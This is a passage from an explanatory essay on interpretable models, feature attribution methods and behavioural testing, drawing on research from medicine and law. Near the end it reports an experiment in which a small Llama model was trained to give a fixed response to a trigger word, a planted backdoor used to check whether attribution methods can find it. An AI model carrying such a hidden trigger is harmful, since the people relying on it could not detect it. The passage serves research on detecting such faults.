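Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves as showing causal effects, because the curves show only correlations. Adding or removing one feature and retraining the model can change the curves for other features.

Suppose a model uses two blood tests of kidney function, urea and creatinine, and that in the data a patient who scores 2 on one always scores 2 on the other. These two formulas then give identical predictions:

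- 0.5 × urea + 0.5 × creatinine
- 1.5 × urea − 0.5 × creatinine

A doctor would accept the first and object to the second, which seems to treat a sign of kidney trouble as protective. Correlation can also hide a fault. If developers drop the asthma feature and retrain, some of its effect can shift to wheezing and chronic lung disease, each with a small score that nobody would question.

Defenders of readable models can reply that the weights accurately describe the calculation. The second formula subtracts for creatinine, so it will predict badly for any patient whose two results differ in an unusual way. The doctor's objection therefore has some merit. The developer can drop one of the tests or allow only positive weights without losing accuracy on the existing data.

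However, if many models score equally well and an expert picks the one that looks right, it looks sensible partly because the expert chose it for that reason. The choice makes the model more reliable only if the expert knows something that isn't in the data.

### Readable formulas with unreadable inputs

Single pixels mean very little, so nobody could make sense of a sum of curves over the pixels of a photograph. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network with a readable last stage. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

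Concept bottleneck models have a similar design. A network scores named concepts, and a simple formula turns those scores into an answer. But a concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage.

In the example of the ducks and hens, suppose the concept is "webbed feet", the network scores it from 0 to 1, and the formula answers "duck" if the score is above 0.75. The network might give the same duck 0.9 on a pond and 0.6 in a yard, because training rewarded correct final answers and the water helped predict them. The formula looks faultless, and both scores seem to mean "yes", but the duck in the yard is classified as a hen. Rounding each score to yes or no before it enters the formula would stop this leak, but it wouldn't help if the network scored the duck in the yard at 0.4.

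The sparrow network has much the same weakness. Rudin is right that the similarities are part of its actual computation, but the network learns its own measure of similarity. A person who sees two matching heads can't tell whether the network compared their shape, their colour or the leaves behind them.

### Conditions that a tree did not need

In a decision tree, the answers to a series of questions lead along a path to a prediction. Some of the questions on that path may be irrelevant to the prediction, though people usually read the path as the reason for it.

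A decision tree might first check whether a patient has a fever, and predict high risk if so. If not, it checks for low blood pressure, and predicts high risk if the patient has it and low risk otherwise. For one patient the path is "no fever, low blood pressure, high risk". Low blood pressure was enough for this prediction, because the tree would also have predicted high risk if the patient had a fever. A reader who sees "no fever" in the path might mistakenly think that the absence of a fever counted towards high risk, and object that it shouldn't.

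Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that the number of unneeded conditions on a path has no upper limit. If the right answer is "yes" whenever at least one of m conditions holds, any tree that always gets it right has a path with m conditions where one would be enough. In trees they fitted to public datasets, an average of 32.1% of paths contained an unneeded condition with one tree-building program and 46.9% with another. In published trees designed to be as small as possible, the figure was between 55% and 75%. One of these trees has a path with five conditions, of which two are enough. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, found a path with 19 conditions, at least 10 of them unnecessary, in a published tree for diagnosing heart disease.

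Rule lists can mislead in the opposite direction. A rule applies only if none of the rules above it did, so someone who reads it alone can miss conditions that mattered. In an unordered set, two rules may apply at once and give conflicting predictions. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva show in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that a person can read off a correct explanation with nothing superfluous if no rules conflict and no conditions are redundant. They also show that widely used programs produce rule sets that don't meet these requirements.

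The path through a tree is still a faithful record of the computation, since the tree did check for the fever, but it is a poor guide to what the prediction depended on. This problem is easy to fix. Izza and colleagues' algorithm drops one condition at a time and checks whether the tree could then reach a different prediction. If it couldn't, the condition was unnecessary. For trees from one of the programs, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree.

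The fix weakens Rudin's argument, though. "Low blood pressure is enough for this tree to predict high risk" is a post-hoc explanation that is shorter than the tree and correct in every case. Her argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model, but an explanation that covers only part of the model's behavior can be exactly right. Computers can quickly prove such explanations correct for trees, but Izza and colleagues note that finding them is computationally hard for several other kinds of model.

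### Size and language

Models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues fitted a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as the best black box they tried, but it had 4,456 terms. A doctor could look up any term but would never read them all, so Caruana and colleagues show the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients.

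One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning to the hospital. The six listed terms, which included 19 hospital stays in the past year and large doses of an antibiotic, together added about 1.5 to the log-odds. Going from the average risk of 9% to 93% takes an increase of about 5, so most of the increase came from terms that aren't on the list. Every number on the list is exact, but a doctor who finds the list reasonable has checked less than a third of the increase.

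Large language models are much harder to replace with readable ones. They contain billions of fitted numbers, and no transparent model can hold a conversation, write software or prove theorems as they do. Rudin's argument still applies where a decision depends on a short table of facts, as with bail, because such decisions don't require a language model. She also accepts using black boxes to explore data while developing a readable model. Similarly, a language model could write a short program that a person then checks and runs without the model. For tasks that only a language model can do, its chain of thought is the closest thing to readable logic, but reading it checks the computation only if the answer depends on what the model wrote there.

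## The case for judging models by behaviour instead

Rudin would give up black boxes so that people can read a model's logic. Other researchers would keep black boxes and rely on harder tests instead of readable logic. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism and treats it as one of the main rivals to explanation in medical machine learning. Its supporters can accept that a good score on an ordinary test set may hide a shortcut and still think that the remedy is a better test.

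### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Much of the argument for judging models by behaviour comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Both treatments were justified because patients got better.

Convincing mechanisms have misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it didn't. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people got more lung cancer, and died more often, than the comparison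 group. Someone who checked only whether the reasoning made sense could have approved both treatments.

A hospital should judge a model as regulators judge a drug, by whether it works for a stated use and whether it works better than what doctors do now. A hospital that picks a less accurate model because people can interpret it will miss some diagnoses that the more accurate one would have caught. Some authors have called this preference a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reject that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, arguing that a less accurate system may serve patients better if doctors can interpret it, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with its output.

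The analogy also suggests an answer to the asthma case. The pneumonia models were right that asthmatics died less often under the usual care. But nobody had tested whether it was safe to send patients home based on that prediction, so no hospital should have used the models to decide admissions, whether or not anyone had read the asthma rule. A model's approval could list the decisions it may inform, just as a drug's licence lists the conditions it may treat. This would have protected the asthmatics, as well as patients affected by any other misleading pattern that nobody had spotted. But the hospital would have had no model for admissions until someone ran a trial.

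### Explanations at the bedside

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection from bias when a doctor is deciding about one patient. They recommend thorough validation instead.

Their objection is narrower than their title suggests. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for judging a single output, because the doctor often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient and falls back on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, for instance, the network may have responded to something else in the same place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify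 black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that a study led from Harvard Medical School also found heatmaps not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mostly a problem with images, since a single pixel has no meaning of its own, while each entry in a health record does. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, a doctor at least knows what glucose is and may have reason to think it irrelevant. That seems right, but it removes only one source of confusion, because the explanation may still misstate how much the glucose level mattered to the model.

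Sceptics also worry that a poor explanation is worse than none. A doctor might double-check a bare prediction but accept the same prediction when a plausible reason comes with it. *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article on Ghassemi's research, warns that explanations could make doctors rely too much on mistaken recommendations. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result "ersatz understanding", in which people wrongly believe they understand the black box better.

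### How much a reasonable explanation should count

Some arithmetic shows when that confidence is justified. Suppose that 100 models have passed a test set, that 30 of them use a shortcut, and that explanations look unreasonable for 80% of the shortcut models and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Shortcut models | Sound models | Chance of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks unreasonable | 24 | 7 | 24 of 31, or 77% |
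| Explanation looks reasonable | 6 | 63 | 6 of 69, or 9% |

A reasonable-looking explanation lowers the chance of a shortcut from 30% to about 9%, and an unreasonable one raises it to about 77%.

Now suppose that explanations look reasonable 95% of the time for both kinds of model. On average, the reviewer will approve 95 of the 100 models, of which 28.5 are shortcut models and 66.5 are sound. Shortcut models make up 30% of those approved, the same share as before the review, so the explanations haven't helped the reviewer tell the two kinds apart.

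Both results follow from Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write with odds:

odds of a shortcut afterwards = odds before × (share of shortcut models with such explanations ÷ share of sound models with such explanations)

In the first case, a reasonable-looking explanation multiplies the odds of 30 to 70 by 20/90. In the second, it multiplies them by 95/95, which leaves them unchanged.

How well explanations can validate a model depends on how much the explanations of sound and faulty models differ. A reader can't judge this difference from one explanation, however good, because a good explanation looks the same in both cases. Measuring it requires comparing explanations from models already known to be sound with explanations from models known to be faulty.

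Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made faulty models on purpose and judged them by their behaviour. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to images that a model had put in other classes. If the model switched to the signal's class more than 85% of the time, they counted it as relying on the signal. If every signal they tested caused a switch less than 10% of the time, they counted the model as normal.

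Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on a scale from 1 (would definitely not recommend the model for use) to 5 (definitely would). The table gives the median ratings from people who were not warned about possible shortcuts.

| What people saw | Normal model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 |
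| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

People shown heatmaps or concept scores rated the shortcut model lower, but only by a point, and a 3 is the middle of the scale, so they didn't reject it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who didn't know what to look for. Even among people who had been warned, only those shown concept scores rejected the shortcut model, with a median rating of 2. The two percentages that the calculation needs can't be worked out from medians, but a reasonable-looking explanation seems to have been weak evidence for these readers.

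Researchers disagree somewhat about how far this result extends. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts and finds that some kinds of explanation may be effective. Adebayo and colleagues tested only image models and acknowledge that they left out many explanation methods.

### Testing one rule at a time

Bayes' rule applies to behavioural tests too. Models that rely on shortcuts and models that don't both pass the ordinary test set, so passing it doesn't help distinguish them. The explanations that look reasonable 95% of the time are uninformative for the same reason. A more useful test would contain cases that a model gets right only if it has learned a particular rule.

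In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) built tests of this kind for legal decisions. They compare the tests to unit tests in software development, where a programmer checks one component of a program on inputs whose correct outputs are known.

Their first example is a fictional benefit for elderly people visiting a spouse in hospital, which Bench-Capon devised in 1993. An applicant must meet six conditions:

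- be at least 60 if a woman or 65 if a man
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient

A computer generated the applicants, so Steging and colleagues knew the right answer for each one. Half were eligible, and the others failed 4.1 conditions on average, which made the ordinary test too easy. A network that ignored age would still reject most applicants who were too young, because they usually failed another condition. Checking only four of the six conditions classifies 98.95% of such applicants correctly.

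In the dedicated test of the age rule, every applicant met the other five conditions, while age and gender varied, so a network that hadn't learned the age rule could no longer get the right answer by using another rule. A second test did the same for the distance rule.

Steging and colleagues trained small neural networks on original data, in which ineligible applicants could fail several conditions, and on redesigned data, in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one. The table shows the smallest network's accuracy, averaged over 50 runs.

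| Training data | Ordinary test | Age rule | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 original applicants | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 original applicants | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 redesigned applicants | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 redesigned applicants | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The first network scored 99% on the ordinary test but did no better on the distance rule than it would have by giving everyone the same answer. Twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little. Redesigning the data helped far more, even with 2,400 applicants, but lowered the ordinary score from 99.0% to 96.1%. A developer who compared those two networks by the ordinary score would have chosen the one that had barely learned two of the six rules.

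The second example uses real law. Under the Dutch civil code, a person has a duty to repair damage if five conditions hold, including that the act is imputable to that person. Steging and colleagues described each case with ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of these scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test and 91% to 94% on the dedicated test for imputability.

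Those last figures are less impressive than they look, because "yes" was the right answer in 87.5% of the dedicated cases. The largest network was always right when the act was imputable, but Steging and colleagues report that it still imposed a duty to repair 87.5% of the time when the act wasn't. Their accuracy figure for the network implies an error rate nearer 68% on those cases, but on either figure it had largely ignored the condition. Even a dedicated test can therefore mislead people who look only at its average.

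The same approach works for language models. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), by the same three researchers, uses generated puzzles about witnesses. Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, and so on, and the model has to decide whether to believe Alice. When each witness accuses the one before, the answer is "yes" if the number of witnesses is odd and "no" if it is even. A program can produce endless new puzzles by changing the names, the claims and the number of witnesses, so a model can't pass by memorising the answers. On chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was right 54.4% of the time, compared with the 52% it would have scored by always answering "yes". Language models have improved greatly since then, but testers can always use longer chains.

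These tests have a large advantage over explanations because they show the model's behaviour directly. When the network gives a 50-year-old the benefit, the tester sees the decision itself and doesn't have to rely on a heatmap or written reasoning, which may not be faithful to how the model reached it.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to know the rule. Steging and colleagues knew it because they had used it to generate the data. They say that their method depends on expert knowledge, and they don't specify how to construct the tests in general. People often use neural networks because nobody can write down the rule, as with recognising a duck. But knowing part of the rule may be enough. Anyone who knows that a duck in a farmyard is still a duck can test a classifier on photographs of ducks in farmyards.

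### X-rays from another hospital

Testing a model on data from somewhere else requires even less knowledge of the rule. If a shortcut depends on how one hospital takes or stores its images, a model that relies on the shortcut should do worse at another hospital.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The 408 positive X-rays in the training data came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American institution. Anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the diagnosis, so a network could use it as a shortcut.

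The networks did very well on held-back X-rays from the same sources, but they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish data, where the positive and negative images came from more similar sources. Performance again fell sharply on the other dataset. They also tried simpler models and a stricter definition of a positive X-ray, but neither closed the gap.

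The drop in performance on new data showed that something was wrong, but not what caused it. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that the researchers then tried to identify the shortcuts. Their heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that show the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

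As with the copyright tag, the researchers edited images to test the features the heatmaps highlighted. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the predicted odds.

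The drop in performance was reason enough not to use the networks, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on data from elsewhere can miss shortcuts too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both datasets, and whether the beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it as a shortcut and still pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use, which is nearly the opposite of what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

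*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a review, found that few studies had tested their models on data from elsewhere. It adds that a model could stay accurate in a new setting while relying on different features there.

### Knowing what to test

The main reply to the sceptics is that somebody has to suspect a fault before writing a test for it, and explanations can prompt that suspicion. Anyone could have tested for the copyright tag in an afternoon, but the tag went unnoticed until heatmaps highlighted it.

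Explanations can also reduce testing. Cinà and colleagues agree that trials should decide whether a medical tool works, but point out that trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients. Developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial starts. On the earlier figures, a hospital that ran trials only on the 69 models with reasonable-looking explanations would waste 6 trials on shortcut models instead of 30. It would also discard 7 sound models, perhaps including the best one, and the beta-carotene trial showed that experts can be wrong about what is plausible.

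The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues limit this reply. Their heatmaps could confirm that a model relied on a visible tag, but only when the person already suspected the tag and looked at images that contained it. In images without the tag, the heatmaps gave little sign that anything was wrong. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model didn't rely on it, which would lead testers to look for faults that weren't there. Such false alarms are tolerable if a test follows, since it will show that the model doesn't rely on the tag, but they are a serious problem if the explanation is the only check.

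Suspicions can also come from elsewhere. Steging and colleagues took theirs from the written rules. DeGrave and colleagues want people who publish medical images to record how they collected and processed them, so that experts can predict likely shortcuts before training a model. This matters most for shortcuts that a heatmap can hardly show. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied two of these in COVID-19 X-rays, contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings. Both are properties of the whole image, so a network that relied on them could still produce a heatmap centred on the lungs. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to detect whether a dataset contained such shortcuts.

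## Whether importance scores reflect what a model computes

A heatmap centred on the lungs is reassuring only if the network relied on the lungs. A reader can't confirm that by looking at the heatmap, so researchers have tested feature attribution methods by deleting the highest-scoring features, scrambling networks, planting shortcuts and building small models whose workings they know completely. Some methods fail these tests badly, and even the better ones are useful only for narrower questions than their users tend to ask.

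### Two ways of calculating scores

LIME, the method behind the husky experiment, runs a model on altered copies of one input and fits a simple formula to the results. Suppose that a model scores film reviews, with higher scores for more favourable ones, and that the review is "not bad". If all the copies count equally, the sum that fits best is

g = −0.5 + 1 × (not) + 0 × (bad)

where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't.

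| Words kept | Model's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 1 | 0.5 |
| not | 0 | 0.5 |
| bad | −1 | −0.5 |
| neither | 0 | −0.5 |

So "bad" gets an importance of zero, although deleting it from the review would lower the model's score from 1 to 0. The word raises the score by 1 when "not" is there and lowers it by 1 when it isn't, and a simple sum can only include the average of those two effects.

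Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they introduced LIME, and suggested telling users how well the formula fits. Here the formula is off by 0.5 every time. They also pointed out that switching patches of a picture on and off doesn't let LIME explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone isn't in any particular patch. The contrast of an X-ray poses the same problem.

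LIME did well on models simple enough to check. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any product review, so they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those words.

Relevance propagation, the method that revealed the copyright tag, instead uses a rule to divide the output backwards through the network, layer by layer. Montavon and colleagues give this as one common version of the rule:

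Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺) × Rₖ

Rⱼ is the relevance of a lower unit j, aⱼ is its activity, and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to a higher unit k. The plus sign means that negative weights count as zero.

Suppose a "duck" unit receives 6 from a detector of webbed feet (activity 2, weight 3), 2 from a detector of bills (activity 1, weight 2) and −4 from a detector of red combs (activity 1, weight −4), so its output is 4. The rule divides this output in the ratio 6 to 2, giving 3 to the feet and 1 to the bill. It gives nothing to the comb, even though the output would have been 8 without it.

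Another version of the rule doubles the positive shares and subtracts the negative ones, which gives 6, 2 and −4. Both sets of scores add up to 4, so we can't use the total to choose between them. Montavon and colleagues recommend the first version by default and the second if the heatmaps are too diffuse. Two people can therefore get different heatmaps for the same network and photograph just by choosing different settings.

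### Deleting what scored highest

If the scores are right, deleting the highest-scoring features should change the output quickly. In the pixel-flipping test, a computer deletes the part of an image with the highest score on a heatmap, records the model's output, deletes the part with the next highest score, and continues until nothing is left. If deleting parts in one heatmap's order takes the output from 10 to 4, 1 and 0, and using another's takes it from 10 to 9, 6 and 0, the first heatmap does better.

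Covering parts of a photograph with black squares makes it unlike anything the network was trained on, so the output may fall even if the deleted parts had little to do with the answer. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates this by comparing attribution methods with random deletion. Some methods pick out isolated pixels, as random deletion does, while others pick out pixels that touch. This difference affects how fast the output falls, regardless of how informative the pixels were.

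Researchers have tried several ways to fix this problem. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) fills each hole with an estimate based on the surrounding pixels, so the picture still looks fairly natural. A more drastic test, remove-and-retrain, deletes the highest-scoring pixels from all the images and trains a new network on what is left. A larger drop in accuracy is supposed to indicate better heatmaps.

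But the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the label. If a method deletes a seven-shaped region from every picture of a 7, the retrained network can learn to recognize that shape. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this leak and a successor test that reduces it by filling the deleted regions with noisy estimates. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that the retrained model also differs from the original, which can make the comparison misleading.

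Some tests leave the input unchanged and compare the scores with what people consider important, but these mostly measure plausibility. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods that do well on automatic tests often fail to pick out the words that people marked as evidence. This could be because the methods are inaccurate or because the model did not use those words. A similar test for images checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object, but a method that always chooses the centre of the picture does well on it.

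### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. After each step, they recalculated the heatmap for the same picture. The random numbers erased what the network had learned, so a heatmap that reflected its learning should have changed.

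| Method | How it scores the image | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a tiny change in each pixel changes the output | Heatmap changed |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients at a late layer, giving a coarse map | Heatmap changed |
| Gradient × input, and Integrated Gradients | Gradients multiplied by pixel values or by their distance from a blank image | Still looked like the object, but with positive and negative scores reshuffled |
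| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

With the last two methods, a reader could have seen a crisp outline of a bird and approved a network that no longer recognised anything. Adebayo and colleagues found that these heatmaps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

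In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0.

Multiplying the gradient by the input helps explain why some heatmaps look right whatever the network has learned. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels have the value zero, so their scores are also zero and only the digit can be highlighted.

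Relevance propagation has a similar weakness. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), its heatmaps still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were given random weights, although a modified version of the method removed much of that structure. A relevance heatmap that neatly traces a horse is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. This doesn't undermine the copyright-tag finding, which the researchers confirmed by editing photographs.

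*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the test's result depends on how the random weights are drawn. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the result also depends on the data, so the test shouldn't be the only basis for comparing methods. Passing the test also proves little about a method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A method that turned the network's weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because the speckle would change with the weights.

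In a related experiment, Singh and colleagues showed eleven people explanations from an accurate network and from a copy with some of its weights randomised, and asked them which network was more accurate. With photographs, the subjects did better than guessing only when the explanations came from a method that scores groups of neighbouring pixels as well as single ones. Integrated Gradients did not help them. Eleven people is a small sample, but the task should have been easy because one network was badly damaged.

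Developers can also make explanations of this kind misleading on purpose.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A damaged network is an artificial case. The planted-shortcut study that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2022 is closer to what a reviewer faces. They measured both the heatmaps and people's reactions to them.

In one task, networks estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. A hospital tag on the X-ray marked children who had not reached puberty. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from a network that relied on the tag with heatmaps from a normal network. They used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

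The first two columns of numbers show how closely the heatmaps matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The last column shows how closely the two networks' heatmaps matched each other on X-rays without a tag.

| Method | Tag present, network relies on it | Tag present, network doesn't rely on it | No tag, shortcut network against normal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
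| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The second column shows the size of the false alarms described in the previous section. They were worse with photographs of dogs. Gradients matched the ideal heatmap slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one with the shortcut (0.71), so a highlighted tag was not evidence that a network used the shortcut.

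Guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal heatmap and also produced the strongest false alarm on the X-rays. This is consistent with its failure in the scrambling test, since a method that mostly traces edges will highlight a sharply printed tag whether or not the network uses it.

The last column is harder to interpret. For three of the methods, the two networks' heatmaps were only weakly similar, which suggests that the networks differed. But a hospital with only one network has no normal network to compare it with, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

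When the shortcut was a blurred background, no heatmap method reliably revealed it, even to someone looking for it. Scores for named concepts gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but they couldn't reveal the blur either. They could reveal the tag only if someone had put it on the list of concepts.

These results are compatible with the successes of inspection, because the copyright tag and the snow were visible in the pictures that people inspected. Reviewers are much less likely to notice a shortcut that is spread over the whole image or absent from the cases they inspect.

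Results for text are also mixed. Bastings and colleagues tested importance methods by planting words as shortcuts, confirming that the classifier used them, and checking whether the methods ranked those words near the top. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the results depended on the task, the dataset and the type of shortcut.

### Limits that follow from the mathematics

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most common methods, measure importance relative to a baseline, such as a blank image or the average of the training data. Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the actual input in small steps and adds up each feature's effect. SHAP switches features from their baseline values to their actual ones in different combinations and averages each feature's effect. With both methods, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

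We can learn little from this rule about what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Suppose three models each use only an applicant's income to predict the chance that a bank approves a loan. The applicant earns £40,000 and the baseline is £0.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 (baseline) | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| £35,000 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| £40,000 (applicant) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
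| £45,000 | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Score for income | +60 points | +60 points | 0 |

Income has the same importance score in models A and B, but a pay rise helps the applicant under A and hurts under B. Models A and C treat applicants near £40,000 identically, yet income's score is 60 points in A and zero in C. Income matters in C despite the zero score.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this isn't a peculiarity of simple examples. Their theorem covers every method whose scores add up in this way and which scores features separately when they don't interact. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in a feature. If the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, there are two models that respond in those two ways and receive the same score. It follows that any rule for reading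 the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects a behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance that it correctly finds the behaviour absent in a model that lacks it. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives 0.5 for each, which is as good as the theorem allows.

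Users do draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. In a study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took scores near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on a trial's result. The requirements may have had no effect, but the scores couldn't establish that.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training produces such awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They moved single features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range and checked whether the scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because the networks there had learned fairly simple relationships. On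 images, every method was close to guessing. However, the image tests changed single pixels, and a person reading a heatmap looks at whole regions, so those results may understate how well heatmaps work in ordinary use.

Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that respond to a watermark ten pixels in size, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. These runs take little computation, but someone has to suspect the watermark before they can test for it.

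*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which concerns rankings of correlated features, like the two kidney tests in an earlier example. Equally accurate models can rely on such features to different degrees, so one model may rely more on urea and another more on creatinine. If the same ranking is used for both models and it orders every pair of features, it must misrepresent one of them. A reviewer who approves the ranking for one model can't assume that it will still hold after developers retrain the model on similar data.

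### Models with a known mechanism

Most of these tests leave some doubt about whether a poor result comes from the explanation or the model. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) removed much of that doubt by building small networks by hand, so they knew what each feature contributed. When a network simply added up weighted inputs, every method they tried was nearly perfect.

They did worse on features that cancel out. For example, a normal temperature might usually lower a patient's predicted risk of death, but it means little if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. In the network that imitates this kind of conflict, gradient-based methods gave both features a score of zero, because the conflict switched off the unit that handled them. A doctor would see neither the temperature nor the drug in the explanation, although their interaction was what mattered.

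The benchmark also revealed a fault in Captum, a popular software library for feature attribution. Its default version of the DeepLIFT method gave large scores to features that had no effect on the prediction. Expertise about patients or horses would not have helped a reader detect this. The error, 62.9 on the benchmark's scale, fell to zero when Lee and colleagues followed the original instructions for the method.

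Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then measured how much of the total importance each method assigned to that word.

| Method | Average share on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 100% |
| Shapley value sampling (a slow way of estimating SHAP-type scores) | 67% |
| LIME | 37% |
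| KernelSHAP (a faster estimate) | 14% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4% |

In a second version of the model, which responded less reliably to the trigger, no method assigned the word more than 8% on average.

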